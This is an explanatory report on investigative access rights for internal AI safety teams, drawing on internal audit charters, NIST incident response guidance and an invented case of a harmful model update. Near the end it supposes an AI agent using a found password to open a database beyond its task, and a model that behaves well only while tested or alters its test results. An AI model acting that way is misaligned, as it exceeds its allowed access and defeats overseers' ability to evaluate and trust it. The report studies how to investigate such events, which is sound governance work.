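# Investigative access rights for internal AI safety teams

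## What an internal investigation needs, and who can grant it

Investigative access is permission to read records and question people to find out what happened. Many companies already give it to internal auditors, who check the company's controls and report to its board, and to incident response teams, who investigate and contain security breaches. Companies that build AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, employ safety teams to find and reduce harm from the models. When a model gives someone dangerous advice, the safety team will want to know what changed, when, and whom it affected. The people who built and shipped the product hold most of the evidence.

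A safety team may be free to open those records and question those people itself, or it may have to ask the teams it is investigating. If it has to ask, those teams decide what to hand over and when, even if everyone means well.

Investigative access is separate from the power to block a release. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo et al., 2025) proposed that companies set up a board and a dedicated team to supervise internal deployment, meaning a company's use of its own models, often unreleased ones, for its own work. It also proposed tiers of access, but these govern who may use a model. A company could let its safety team read every log without giving it a vote on deployment, and the body with the power to halt a deployment might not be allowed to read any logs.

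Outside auditors usually see less than insiders can. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes two cases. The research organisation METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models, relying mainly on the company's responses to detailed assumptions and inspecting little of the sensitive evidence directly. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, got time-limited and rate-limited access to the written reasoning of two OpenAI models. Companies limit outsiders' access partly because they fear leaks, which is a weaker reason to limit access for staff who already work inside the company's security perimeter.

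### The records, and who holds them

Product logs are records of what users or staff sent to a model, what it returned, and what the system did. An AI agent is a model that carries out tasks with tools such as a web browser. According to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025), a full log for an agent contains the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the user's request, any web page or tool output the model took in, its written reasoning, its answer or action, and the time of each. An investigator can often tell from these whether the problem began with the user, with a malicious instruction hidden in a web page, or with neither. The written reasoning does not always match the process that produced the answer, so it needs some caution. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers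 still had no standard way to analyse such logs, and suggests one. The engineers who run the product usually control the log system, and privacy or legal staff often decide who may read users' conversations.

Storage is where a company keeps its files: training data, test results, internal documents, and checkpoints, which are saved copies of a model. An investigator with the checkpoints from before and after an update can compare how the two versions respond to the same question. An investigator who also has the training data can look for the examples that taught the bad behaviour. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) cautions that the methods for this give indications rather than proof and are often approximate in large models. Research and training teams usually own these files. Checkpoints tend to have the tightest restrictions because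 anyone who copies one has the model.

Code history is the dated record of who changed code, prompts or settings, and who approved each change. It includes approvals because many software companies have engineers review one another's work before it goes live. *Building Secure and Reliable Systems*, a handbook by Google staff (Adkins, Beyer and colleagues, 2020), recommends such review for code, configuration and access requests. Engineering teams run the system that holds these records, which may well be the easiest for a safety team to open. The handbook's chapter *Design for Least Privilege*, by Barrett, Joyner and Ward, defends broad access to source code, partly because it makes it harder for an engineer to write something inappropriate unnoticed.

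A list of changes does not always identify the cause. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which then flattered users excessively. Ezell and colleagues quote the company's explanation that changes that "had looked beneficial individually" may have caused the problem in combination. An investigator with only the code history would have seen a list of changes that looked harmless, and would also have needed storage to test them together.

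The less of this evidence an investigator has, the less certain the conclusion can be. Dehghantanha and Homayoun imagine a case in which a financial firm's AI assistant steers clients towards a fraudulent product. The model's developer has the training data and traces the fault to poisoned examples with high confidence. The firm, with only its own logs and prompts, reaches medium confidence, and a regulator who sees only the outputs reaches low confidence. Dehghantanha and Homayoun define these levels by what the investigator can obtain, regardless of where the investigator works. By that measure, a safety team that can only type questions into the finished product can reach only low confidence, like the regulator, even though its employer holds all the evidence.

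Safety staff also start with different parts of the evidence. Alignment researchers study how to make models behave as intended, and usually work with checkpoints and training data. Evaluators test models for dangerous abilities, mostly before release, so they have test results but often can't see live use. Risk officers apply the company's safety framework, its published policy for assessing and managing severe risks, and tend to read reports rather than raw records. Trust-and-safety teams enforce usage rules and handle abuse by users, and are the most likely to read real conversations. TechNadu's *ChatGPT Conversations May Be Reviewed and Sent to Police If Deemed 'Dangerous'* quotes OpenAI describing "a small team trained on our usage policies" that may ban accounts. All of these teams can miss a fault that began in training and is visible only in conversations.

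### Authority, permission, survival and cooperation

An investigation needs written authority, technical permission, records that still exist, and people willing to talk. A company can provide any of these without the others.

A team's formal authority usually comes from a sentence in its charter, the document that states its purpose, authority and reporting line. Internal auditors' charters can draw on professional standards that call for unrestricted access. But even with a charter, a team can't open a database until somebody changes a setting in the access system.

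An investigator can also have access without authority. An engineer who has moved to the safety team may still have working credentials from an old job but no authority to use them for an investigation. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* lists "improper system access" and "bypassing access controls" among security violations, so an employee there who suspects a problem cannot search systems for evidence without authorization.

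Investigators cannot recover a deleted record, whatever authority or permission they have. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years where it had detected a violation of its usage policies. Some business customers have agreements under which the developer stores nothing by default. CX Today's *OpenAI Wants Enterprises to Trust Its Frontier Models With Sensitive Customer Data* reports that when customers require OpenAI's newest safeguards to work this way, the company receives a signal about the type of risky activity, but its staff cannot read the retained content. Other evidence lasts less than a second. Dehghantanha and Homayoun rank nine kinds of evidence by how fast they vanish, from the working memory of the AI chips to the training data. Logs come fifth, and the usual problem with them is that they may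 never have been recorded.

Investigators also need to talk to staff. Code history may show which engineer changed a setting, but only that engineer may know why. Gomez and colleagues similarly argue that without interviews, walkthroughs and incident records, an auditor can judge how a company designed its controls but not whether staff follow them. Engineers may be busy or defensive, or may have left, and whether the company can oblige them to answer depends on employment terms and the law.

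### How access controls work

Most access systems start from least privilege, the rule that each person gets only the access their job requires. They usually apply it through role-based access control, which David Ferraiolo and Rick Kuhn formalised in 1992 and which became the predominant model, according to NIST's *Role Based Access Control* page. An administrator defines a role with certain permissions, and everyone assigned to the role gets them. If the company has never defined a role for safety investigators, each investigation begins with a request for an exception.

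The November 2024 version of OpenAI's security terms for business customers follows this pattern. Only employees whose jobs involve supporting delivery of the service get credentials for the environment it runs in. Requests for access to systems that store customer data require review and approval, and the company keeps an audit trail of requests for data. It is unclear whether investigating a harmful answer counts as supporting delivery.

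The safety team's independence depends partly on who approves the exception. *SP 800-53*, a catalogue of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists the system owner, business owner, senior security officer and senior privacy official as examples of people who approve privileged accounts. In a safety investigation, the system owner or business owner may well manage the team under investigation. To keep its safety team independent, a company would have to send access requests to security or privacy staff, or create a role with the access approved in advance.

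Many systems require a second person to approve sensitive actions. NIST's glossary entry for *dual authorization* also requires each of the two people to be capable of spotting an incorrect procedure. Barrett and colleagues worry about approvers who are too compliant, such as an engineer who doesn't feel able to reject a manager's request, and they consider the control of little value unless people can say no. In an internal investigation, it matters as much that an approver from the team under investigation can refuse a proper request. Barrett and colleagues also recommend that the requester cite an incident or ticket number, which software can check against the data requested, and that the permission expire after a set time. These measures help because a narrow, expiring request is harder to refuse on grounds of privacy.

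Emergency access is temporary permission to open restricted records. The company logs each use and reviews it afterwards. Engineers often call it "break-glass" access, after fire alarms. NIST describes an audited override that only roles chosen beforehand by the organisation may use, in situations such as a threat to human life. It also recommends that emergency accounts switch off automatically. A safety team may not be covered. Barrett and colleagues would generally reserve the mechanism for the engineers who keep the service running, since its main purpose is to let them back in when the access system itself fails.

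The last control is an access log. O'Reilly's *Investigating Systems*, another chapter of the Google handbook, warns at the start that even read-only access for debugging creates a risk of abuse. The same risk applies to safety staff. A useful log lists the person, time, record and reason for each access. Barrett and colleagues note that an entry showing only that someone opened a session on a powerful system gives a reviewer almost no information. Google typically has teammates review emergency access, because they know what normal work looks like, and leaves the search for outside intruders to a central team. In a safety investigation, however, review by teammates of the people under investigation would show those teammates what the investigators have been reading.

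### An invented example: the day-38 investigation

In this invented example, a company updates its AI assistant on day 0 with a newly trained model, a rewritten system prompt and a looser setting on the filter that stops dangerous answers. From then on, the assistant sometimes gives users working instructions for producing a toxic gas at home. On day 38, an evaluator on the safety team finds one of these answers in a user's complaint. The company deletes product logs after 30 days, so the oldest surviving log dates from day 8. The team therefore cannot compare the assistant's behaviour before and after the update by reading conversations.

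| Evidence | What it would establish | Who usually holds it | State on day 38 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product logs, days 8 to 38 | What users asked and what the assistant answered | Product engineers; privacy staff approve reading | Intact, but the oldest day disappears every day |
| Product logs, days 0 to 7 | How soon the harm began, and whom it reached first | Product engineers | Deleted |
| Conversations flagged as abuse | Some cases from the missing days | Trust-and-safety team | May survive under a longer retention period |
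| Old and new checkpoints, training data | Whether the new model is at fault, and why | Training team | Intact unless someone has cleared space |
| Test results from before release | Whether anyone saw the problem before day 0 | Evaluators | Intact |
| Code history for the prompt and filter | What changed, who changed it, who approved | Product engineers | Intact |
| Messages and documents about the release | What people knew, and why they went ahead | Product managers; IT or legal staff control searches | Depends on the retention period for messages |

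Suppose the safety team's charter allows it to read any record that bears on safety. The access system has no matching role, so the evaluator's request goes to the owner of the log system, a manager in the group that shipped the update. That manager is busy with a fix and doesn't approve the request until day 43. By then, the logs from days 8 to 12 have also been deleted, unless someone has suspended deletion. The team's first request on day 38 should therefore be to stop the deletion. This doesn't show anyone's conversations to anyone, although it keeps them longer than users expected. Ezell and colleagues recommend a similar arrangement, with a default retention period that the developer can extend when an incident needs further investigation.

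The team also needs to interview the engineer who rewrote the prompt and changed the filter, the colleague who approved both, the researchers who chose the new training data, the evaluators who tested the update, and the product manager who set the release date. Their managers control their time. Support staff who handled complaints in the first eight days matter more than usual because their notes and memories are among the few remaining sources for those days.

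With the old and new versions of the model, the prompt and the filter setting, the team can rerun the surviving questions through all eight combinations and see which combinations produce the dangerous answers. It will have to ask each question many times, since a model's answers vary between runs. This may well identify the cause, but it will not show how many people received the instructions between day 0 and day 7.

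## Internal audit charters and the right to unrestricted access

In the day-38 example, the safety team's charter let it read any record that bears on safety, but a manager in the group under investigation still took five days to open the logs. Internal auditors often examine teams that would rather not be audited. Their profession, which Gomez and colleagues date to the 1930s, has written detailed rules for getting access anyway. Auditors get their right of access from the board of directors, which has authority over every manager in the company.

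### How the board creates the authority

The head of internal audit (the chief audit executive) reports to the board, usually through its audit committee, but often reports to the chief executive for day-to-day administration. A manager who turns an auditor away is therefore defying the board, which can dismiss senior executives, including that manager's boss.

The rules come from the *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024) of the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), a global professional association. The standards apply to everyone who provides internal audit services. They took effect on January 9, 2025, a year after publication, according to the IIA's web page *Complete Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024).

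Standard 6.1 covers the internal auditors' mandate, which is their authority, role and responsibilities. The chief audit executive must give the board the information it needs to set the mandate, and must record the mandate in a charter that the board approves. Standard 6.2 sets the minimum contents of the charter, which must include the purpose of internal auditing, a commitment to the standards, the mandate, and the auditors' position and reporting lines. The IIA's guidance on 6.1 says that the auditors' authority comes from reporting directly to the board.

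Internal audit's authority is only as strong as the board. The IIA defines "board" as an organisation's highest governing body. Where there is no such body, the organisation's head and senior management can count as the board, so a company's auditors would depend on the chief executive for the right to investigate him or her.

### Requirements, essential conditions and considerations

The IIA's provisions on access are spread across three categories of text that carry different weight. Requirements bind the auditors, essential conditions describe what the board and senior management need to do for internal audit to work, and considerations are advice on how to put a standard into practice.

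| Standard | What it provides | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 6.1 Mandate | The chief audit executive documents the mandate in a charter that the board approves | Requirement |
| 6.1 Mandate | The auditors' authority allows unrestricted access to activities across the organisation, including records, personnel and property | Consideration |
| 6.2 Charter | The charter covers unrestricted access and how the auditors get it | Consideration |
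| 6.3 Support | The board and senior management work to enable unrestricted access to data, records, information, personnel and physical properties | Essential condition |
| 7.1 Independence | The chief audit executive tells the board of incidents that may have impaired independence | Requirement |
| 7.1 Independence | An attempt by management to restrict access may impair independence | Consideration |
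| 13.3 Scope | The chief audit executive takes unresolved limits on access to the board | Requirement |

The central provision, in 6.3, is thus an essential condition, probably because a professional association has no authority over a company's directors. If directors or executives reject the condition, the chief audit executive must explain to them, with examples, how its absence may affect the auditors' work. The two sides may agree on a substitute, and the chief audit executive then documents it and the reasons for it. If they don't agree, the chief audit executive may conclude that the internal audit function cannot conform to the standards. The IIA advises documenting the directors' or executives' reasons and making them available to the outside assessor who reviews the function at least every five years. If the function doesn't conform, the company can't claim that it does, which may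 embarrass the company but doesn't give the auditors access.

The audit mandate also limits "unrestricted" access. Standard 6.3 covers what is "necessary to fulfill the internal audit mandate", and the IIA lets a company confine that mandate to part of its business or to certain kinds of work. An AI company whose auditors cover only financial reporting could truthfully call their access unrestricted and still keep them out of the product logs. Readers of such a charter should therefore check its scope before its access clause.

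### The access and assistance clauses

Under the IIA's model *Internal Audit Charter*, a template for companies to adapt, the board gives the auditors "full and unrestricted access" to functions, data, records, information, property and personnel "pertinent to carrying out internal audit responsibilities". The template also lets the auditors choose their subjects and set the scope of their work. This suggests that the auditors, rather than the team they are examining, judge what is pertinent.

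Another clause authorises the auditors to "obtain assistance from the necessary personnel". They will often need it, because someone unfamiliar with a log system may not know what many of its fields mean. But the clause doesn't explicitly require any employee to help. The model charter also bars auditors from directing the work of employees outside the internal audit function, unless the company has assigned those employees to help them.

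Southern Illinois University is more explicit about employees. The SIU System's *Authority and Professional Standards*, its public statement of the auditors' powers, grants unrestricted access and states that all employees "are expected to cooperate, prioritize, and assist". The word "prioritize" helps in the common case where an engineer is willing to talk but busy. The statement doesn't mention a penalty for refusing.

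In the UK and Ireland, the Chartered IIA's *Internal Audit Code of Practice* (2025) calls for "unrestricted and timely" access, including to board and executive committee papers. It would also give auditors the right to attend executive committee meetings, where they might hear about a risky launch before it happens. It recommends that companies publish their audit charters, which would let outsiders see what access the auditors formally have. The code is a benchmark of good practice, and companies apply it in proportion to their nature, scope and complexity.

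Auditors in the public sector may have more secure access rights, because a public body usually can't rewrite the statute that sets their mandate, whereas a private company's board can rewrite a charter at its next meeting. The IIA (2024) publishes a version of the template for public-sector auditors with the same access clause and a space for the law or regulation that contains their mandate.

### What happens when someone refuses

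If a product manager won't give internal auditors access to the logs, Standard 13.3 requires the auditors to discuss the restriction with management and try to resolve it. If that fails, the chief audit executive must take it to the board. Standard 8.1 also requires the chief audit executive to give the board the facts of any disagreement that may affect the auditors' ability to do their job, so that the board can consider whether to intervene. The board may tell the chief executive to provide access or side with the manager.

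Most managers who want to keep an auditor out will probably delay rather than refuse. The IIA's guidance on Standard 7.1 lists failing to provide requested information in a timely manner as an example of interference. It sets no deadline, so a board that wants one has to write it into the charter.

The auditors cannot punish anyone, but they can report what happened. The model charter commits the chief audit executive to telling the board about any interference and how it affected the work. Standard 14.1 also requires auditors who cannot obtain relevant evidence to decide whether to report that as a finding. A manager who withholds logs therefore risks being reported to the board. This threat should work well on a middle manager, but less well on a chief executive whom the board doesn't want to oppose.

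Whether auditors can escalate limits on their access to the board depends on how they classify the investigation. Standard 13.3 defines these limits as a problem in assurance work, in which auditors independently assess a company's controls. The IIA lists forensic services as an example of advisory work, and auditors may have to agree on the scope of that work with whoever requested it. A product group that asks auditors to investigate an incident as advisers may therefore get a say in what they examine. Auditors who want the right to escalate should open the investigation as assurance.

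### The duty of confidentiality

Auditors also have duties in how they use the information they can access. Standard 5.1 requires them to follow the relevant laws and policies when they use it, so a charter doesn't exempt them from privacy law. The standard also forbids them to use information for personal gain or against the organisation's legitimate and ethical objectives. Standard 5.2 requires them to protect what they learn and not to disclose it to unauthorised parties, unless they have a legal or professional responsibility to disclose it.

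The IIA suggests, but does not require, practical checks on auditors who might pry. It notes that a company may monitor auditors' access, and advises revoking their digital permissions once they no longer need the data. It also advises the chief audit executive to reassess periodically what access the auditors need. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, found in 2022 that some of its audit staff had obtained journalists' user data, so AI companies would do well to make these checks compulsory.

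### The three lines model, and where a safety team fits

The IIA's three lines model divides responsibility for risk within a company. The first line consists of the teams that make and sell the product, which are ultimately responsible for managing its risks. The second consists of specialists, such as compliance staff, who advise and challenge those teams. The third, internal audit, gives the board an independent view of how well the other two are doing. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2024) reports that most listed companies have adopted the model, though it has critics.

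An AI company's safety team mostly belongs with the specialists, because it advises the people who build the models and sometimes tells them they are wrong. Alignment researchers who train models themselves are closer to the product teams. The IIA's access rules were written for auditors and don't cover either group. A safety team that wants the same right needs either its own charter from the board or auditors to investigate on its behalf.

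The company could also assign safety researchers to an audit, but the model charter bars auditors from assessing operations they were responsible for within the previous year. An evaluator who tested an update before its release could explain the tests to the auditors but shouldn't judge the tests.

### Schuett's case for internal audit at AI developers

Schuett notes that most non-executive directors work part-time and rely on executives for information, and that executives may tell them what they want to hear. A chief audit executive tells the board how far to trust the chief risk officer's report of how large a risk is.

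Schuett sees much for auditors to check at companies that build the most advanced models. The people who develop a model often test it as well, and they may play down worrying results, consciously or not. The safety frameworks that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had published at the time included commitments to pause if safeguards fell short, but a pause would have been so expensive that staff had a strong incentive to find the safeguards adequate. Auditors could attend the meetings where staff made such judgements, interview the participants and read the documents. They could also receive reports from whistleblowers, who may trust them more than a team that answers to management.

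The OpenAI board members who dismissed chief executive Sam Altman in 2023 are Schuett's example of directors who lacked information. They reportedly felt that Altman had withheld important information from them. Schuett says it is difficult to tell what internal auditors would have changed, and doesn't claim that they would have prevented the crisis.

The evidence that internal audit works comes from other industries. The studies Schuett reviews associate it with stronger internal controls and better fraud prevention, among other things. Some of this may be because well-run companies are more likely to set up good audit departments. Schuett found no earlier investigation of the benefits and limitations of internal audit at leading AI developers. Based on public information, those developers didn't seem to have internal audit functions, but Schuett acknowledged that they might have had them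 without announcing it or under another name.

### Four kinds of information

Gomez and colleagues examine what such auditors would need to see. They wrote partly with the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI in mind. Signatories to the code are expected to assign responsibility for assuring the board that their risk management is adequate. The paper sorts a developer's information into four classes taken from earlier work on outside compliance reviews.

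| Class | Examples | What auditors lose without it | Suggested access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | Organisation charts, board minutes, policies | Sound planning, and any serious review of the board's oversight | Ordinary company systems |
| Procedural | Internal procedures, system documentation, test methods | The ability to judge whether controls are well designed | Ordinary systems, with a confidentiality agreement and handling rules |
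| Operational | Interviews, walkthroughs, incident records | The ability to tell whether controls work in practice | Controlled access, interview protocols, supervised review of messages |
| Technical | Model weights, logs, code, test results | All assurance about the model, and much of it about the systems around it | Clean room, time limits, monitored sessions |

A day-38 investigation would rely mostly on technical and operational information, the two most sensitive classes. An auditor who saw only the policies might find nothing wrong. Gomez and colleagues cite Equifax, the credit-reporting company, which had documented risk registers and incident policies before its 2017 breach but had left known vulnerabilities unpatched.

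Less access can still be enough for a narrow question. METR reviewed how OpenAI had tested whether outsiders could retrain its gpt-oss-120b model to reach dangerous levels of ability. According to Gomez and colleagues, METR based its recommendations on documentation of the method alone, without access to the weights or any tests of its own. This kind of review can find a badly designed test, but it can't show that staff ran it as described.

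Auditors give "reasonable" assurance when they have sufficient evidence and "limited" assurance when they have seen less. Gomez and colleagues want auditors who can't get technical access to offer only limited assurance and to explain how the gaps affect their conclusions. This would at least stop a company from restricting its auditors and then advertising a clean report.

For the sensitive material, they suggest three arrangements that a company can combine:

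- **Tiered access** applies least privilege to the auditors themselves. Generalists get read-only access to policies, governance documents, and personnel and finance records. Technical evaluators also get model weights, records of adversarial testing, and forensic files from security incidents.
- **A clean room** is a closed computing environment in which an auditor can examine material but not take it away. It has no outside network connection, and the company disables the clipboard, external drives and screen capture and logs everything the auditor does. For the most sensitive items, such as the encryption keys for the weights, the auditor would have to come to a secure room at the company's headquarters.
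- **Time and rate limits** let an auditor query a model or read its hidden reasoning for a set period and at a set volume. This makes it hard to extract material on a large scale.

### Theft, expertise, friction and capture

The most serious objection to broad access is that someone could steal the model. A thief with the weights can run the model without the company's safeguards, and each person with access to the weights is another whom an attacker could bribe or hack. Gomez and colleagues accept that full technical access carries the highest security risk of the four access classes. They reply that clean rooms reduce this risk, and that a company can keep data in-house by using its own employees.

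The risk of theft seems a stronger objection to giving auditors files than to letting them run tests. An investigator can query the versions of a model from before and after an update without holding a copy of either. Tracing a fault through the training data requires deeper access, so a clean room is worth the inconvenience in that case. The risk of theft gives a company little reason to withhold the code history for a prompt or filter, since many of its engineers can already open it.

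Another difficulty is finding auditors who understand the technology. Schuett concedes that the benefits depend on whether individual auditors can spot bad practices. AI companies employ many people who could, but most of them helped to build or test the systems they would audit. Gomez and colleagues favour a permanent chief audit executive who brings in outside specialists for particular audits, with the most sensitive material reserved for internal staff. They also point out that ordinary security and IT auditing skills transfer well to checking logging and access controls. Some other questions, such as why nobody read a test result before a launch, can also be asked by an auditor who doesn't know machine learning.

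Audits also slow people down. In an illustrative plan by Gomez and colleagues, a single audit of how a company tests its models for cyberattack abilities takes 100 days of auditors' time, and engineers have to answer the auditors' questions. An unscheduled review of an urgent problem takes six to eight weeks. Major model releases are roughly 110 days apart, according to the same paper, so even an urgent review could take up half the time between them. Collecting evidence automatically would spare engineers many requests, but somebody has to build and secure the system. After an incident, much of the engineers' work is unavoidable, because they will have to explain to someone what happened. But the people the auditors most want to interview are probably working on the fix.

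Schuett also warns that senior management can capture internal audit, which would leave it independent in name only. The IIA's standards make it an essential condition that the board authorise the appointment and removal of the chief audit executive. The standards have the board give senior management input on the chief audit executive's pay, while the model charter has the board approve it. An AI company should prefer the model charter's version, because a senior manager who sets the auditor's pay can discourage awkward questions without refusing access.

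### The day-38 investigation under an audit charter

Suppose the company in the day-38 example has internal auditors who work under the IIA's model charter, and their mandate covers the safety of the company's AI models. The evaluator who finds the dangerous answer reports it to the chief audit executive, who opens an assurance investigation that afternoon.

If the company has given its auditors a standing read-only role in the log system, they can begin at once. If it hasn't, their request goes to the same busy manager, who may again take until day 43. But the chief audit executive can treat the delay as interference, raise it with the manager's superiors, and then call the chair of the audit committee. Waiting for a formal meeting would take too long, since boards typically hold them about once a quarter.

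Stopping the deletion is harder. The charter lets the auditors read records but bars them from directing the product engineers, so they can only ask for the deletion to stop. They can also use the read-only role to copy the logs into their own working papers. The IIA lists extracting data directly from a company's systems as an ordinary way to gather evidence, although privacy law may limit how much they can copy. They would need to copy the logs on day 38, because an urgent review lasts six to eight weeks, and by the end the company would have deleted every log that existed when the review began.

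The auditors can request an interview with the engineer who changed the prompt and the filter, and can tell the board if the engineer declines. They have no logs for days 0 to 7 and must decide whether to report that as a finding. Gomez and colleagues include a similar sample finding, in which a company purged key data under its standard retention period before anyone investigated. They suggest keeping flagged sessions for longer, for example 90 days. That would have saved only any first-week conversations that the company's systems had flagged, and the company had loosened its filter on day 0.

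## Security incident response charters and emergency authority

Internal auditors may read almost anything, but they can't order a product engineer to switch something off. Incident response teams exist to stop attacks in progress, so their charters usually cover what they may disconnect or shut down and often leave out what they may read. A safety team that adopted this model could act faster and perhaps stop logs from being deleted. Before using these powers, it would have to show that the problem counts as an incident.

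### What changes when a team declares an incident

Investigators normally request access and wait for it, but during an incident the company follows a plan agreed in advance. The current US guidance is NIST's *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (SP 800-61 Revision 3; Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025). It recommends declaring an incident when events meet criteria that the organisation has already defined, and then carrying out the response plan. Everyone with a role in the response should have the authority to perform it by then.

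Nelson and colleagues want responders to have the findings of log analysis at all times, including before an incident. Under their guidance, declaring an incident does not itself open any records. A declaration opens closed records only if the company has linked it to the access system. For example, the software might grant temporary permission to anyone on the response team who enters a valid incident number, or the declaration might activate an emergency account. Without such a link, responders must still request access, although they have a good reason to ask for it to be granted quickly.

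Declaring an incident also brings in engineers, who will probably answer a page sooner than an auditor's email. Under the software company GitLab's published *Security Incident Response Guide*, the security engineer on call pages an incident manager when a case needs escalation, and the manager gathers technical staff from other teams. In the most severe cases, responders who can't contain the problem can also call in the developers on duty.

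### Levels of authority

*Handbook for Computer Security Incident Response Teams (CSIRTs)* (West-Brown, Stikvoort and colleagues, 2003) sets out the usual way to classify a response team's authority, which is by its power over its "constituency", the people and systems it serves. Carnegie Mellon University published the handbook and is home to the CERT Coordination Center, one of the first such teams, which began work after a worm disabled a large part of the internet in 1988.

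West-Brown and colleagues illustrate the levels with a flaw in a widely used network program. Attackers can use the flaw to take over a system, and a patch is available, but some systems don't have it yet.

- **Full authority:** The team can order everyone to disconnect from the network until they have installed the patch, and can cut off those who don't comply.
- **Shared authority:** The team takes part in the decision. It can press people to disconnect and help them coordinate, but it can't make them do it.
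- **No authority:** The team can pass on the warning and try to persuade people to install the patch.

The handbook also describes indirect authority, which is rarer and lets a team pressure its constituency through sanctions. A large network operator has this influence over the internet providers that depend on its service.

These levels describe power to act, but they also affect what a team can find out. West-Brown and colleagues note that a team with no authority may be unable to trace incidents or detect intrusions, unless a contract makes up for the lack of authority. This is probably because other people hold the records the team would need. An AI company's safety team that can only advise product groups is in much the same position.

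According to AusCERT's (2017) history of Australian incident response, many of the problems of an early team called SERT came from how it was formed: "it had no authority to act, it just existed." Its staff had to spend a long time convincing people that they needed the team.

Carnegie Mellon researchers also asked teams what authority they had. For *State of the Practice of Computer Security Incident Response Teams (CSIRTs)*, Killcrece, Kossakowski and colleagues (2003) collected answers from 29 teams in 12 countries, mostly in the summer of 2002. Of these teams, 34% reported full authority, 24% shared authority and 24% none. Every non-profit team reported none. The researchers warned that this was not a statistical sample, and about half of the teams were military or educational. The figures are also more than twenty years old, so they are poor evidence about companies today. But they show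 that an organisation could set up a formal response team without giving it authority over anyone.

Killcrece and colleagues found that 41% of the incident response teams they studied were in the IT department, which often runs the systems a team has to investigate. A safety team that reports to the head of product would have a similar conflict of interest.

### What NIST recommends

Revision 3 replaced a guide from 2012. Nelson and colleagues explain that incidents were relatively rare then and organisations usually recovered within a day or two, whereas recovery now often takes weeks or months and involves people across the organisation. The new edition concentrates on management and leaves out most technical instructions because they change too quickly. Private companies can choose whether to follow it.

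According to Nelson and colleagues, most incident response policies contain the same elements:

- a statement of management's commitment
- the policy's purpose and objectives
- its scope, meaning whom and what it covers, and when
- definitions of terms such as "incident" and "investigation"
- roles, responsibilities and authorities
- guidelines for ranking incidents, starting recovery and other important steps
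- performance measures

The example given under authorities is a list of the roles that may confiscate, disconnect or shut down equipment. Confiscation is the closest of these to investigative access, since an investigator who takes a laptop can usually read the files on it. But most of the evidence about an AI model is on shared servers, which an investigator can't take away. An AI company could also list the roles that may read relevant records and suspend their deletion.

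The guidance also describes roles for leadership, legal staff, and asset owners. Leadership oversees and funds the response, and may reserve the most drastic decisions for itself, such as shutting down a critical service. Legal staff check that plans comply with the law, including privacy law, and advise responders when a case could lead to a lawsuit or prosecution. Asset owners, the people responsible for particular systems or data, can advise on what to restore first, and responders should keep them informed.

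A system owner may normally approve requests for access, but Nelson and colleagues don't list this among asset owners' roles in an incident. If a company's policy removed the need for the owner's approval during incidents, a product manager couldn't hold up an investigation of their own product. The policy would have to be explicit, since the guidance doesn't forbid owners from controlling access during an incident.

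### What published charters contain

*Expectations for Computer Security Incident Response* (Brownlee and Guttman, 1998), better known as RFC 2350, gives internet engineers a template for incident response charters. It requires every team to have a charter that states its mission, constituency, sponsoring organisation and authority. A company's team gets its authority from management. The charter should distinguish the systems the team serves from those it controls, because the team may have no right to intervene in some of the systems it is supposed to protect.

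Brownlee and Guttman also warn that a team that discloses its authority may expose itself to legal claims, and they advise consulting a lawyer. This may be one reason public charters are vague. If a company announced that its safety team could read every log, it might later have to explain why nobody had read an important one.

Two detailed public examples, from GitLab and Carnegie Mellon University, set out what responders can do in an incident but don't expressly give them a right to read logs. GitLab lets its response team permit or deny the operation of an affected system. The team also revokes leaked passwords and keys immediately, even before it knows what will stop working. Carnegie Mellon's *Incident Response Procedure* has handlers gather, preserve and analyse evidence, and management backs investigations of significant risks even if they interrupt service. Both examples rely on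 responders being able to get the evidence, which is reasonable for a security team that already runs the monitoring tools. A safety team usually doesn't run them, so it would need the right in writing.

Other universities have published policies with some of the provisions a safety team would want. Appalachian State University's *ASU Computer Security Incident Response Team (CSIRT)* gives the team authority to manage all of the university's security incidents centrally. The team also offers forensic investigations. McNeese State University's *Information Technology Incident Response Plan* requires every user to cooperate in investigations.

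Carnegie Mellon University also plans for incidents in which a responder may be involved. If a handler is a person of interest, the coordinator assigns someone else. If the coordinator is a person of interest, the chief information security officer replaces them, and the chief information officer replaces the security officer under the same condition. AI companies could copy this rule and extend it to anyone who built or approved the model under investigation.

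Declaring an incident can also limit who has access to information about it. According to GitLab's *Security Incident Response Team* page, software creates a private project for each incident and adds the person who reported it. Responders add other staff as needed, and a fixed list of people joins automatically in the most severe cases. Secrecy makes sense when the suspect may be a colleague, but a safety team that isn't on the list may know less about a problem after the declaration than it did before. Adding the team to the list would take the company almost no effort.

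### Which AI failures count as incidents

All of this depends on how an incident is defined. Nelson and colleagues use the definition from a 2014 US law on federal information security. It covers any event that endangers the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or a system "without lawful authority", or that violates the law, security policies or procedures, or acceptable use policies. It also covers imminent threats.

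A stolen model clearly qualifies, because the thief has broken the confidentiality of the company's files.

When an AI agent exceeds its permissions, such as by finding a password and using it to open a database that its task didn't cover, this usually qualifies as a security incident. The examples of incidents in NIST's guidance all involve an attacker, but the definition requires only an "occurrence", so nobody has to decide whether the model meant any harm. An agent that had permission to delete files and deleted the wrong ones is harder to classify, because the company would have to decide whether permission granted by mistake is still authority.

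A model deceiving its evaluators probably doesn't qualify as a security incident. The model might recognise a test and behave well until the test is over, but nobody has broken into anything, and the logs accurately record what the model did. If the model had altered the file of test results, that would be a breach of integrity, and the security team could treat it like any other tampering.

A harmful update that the right people approved is the hardest case to classify as a security incident, because the company had the right to change its own product. The update might still count if someone broke a policy, for example by skipping a required test. But the safety team may need to read the records to find out whether that happened, and it can't read them until someone declares an incident.

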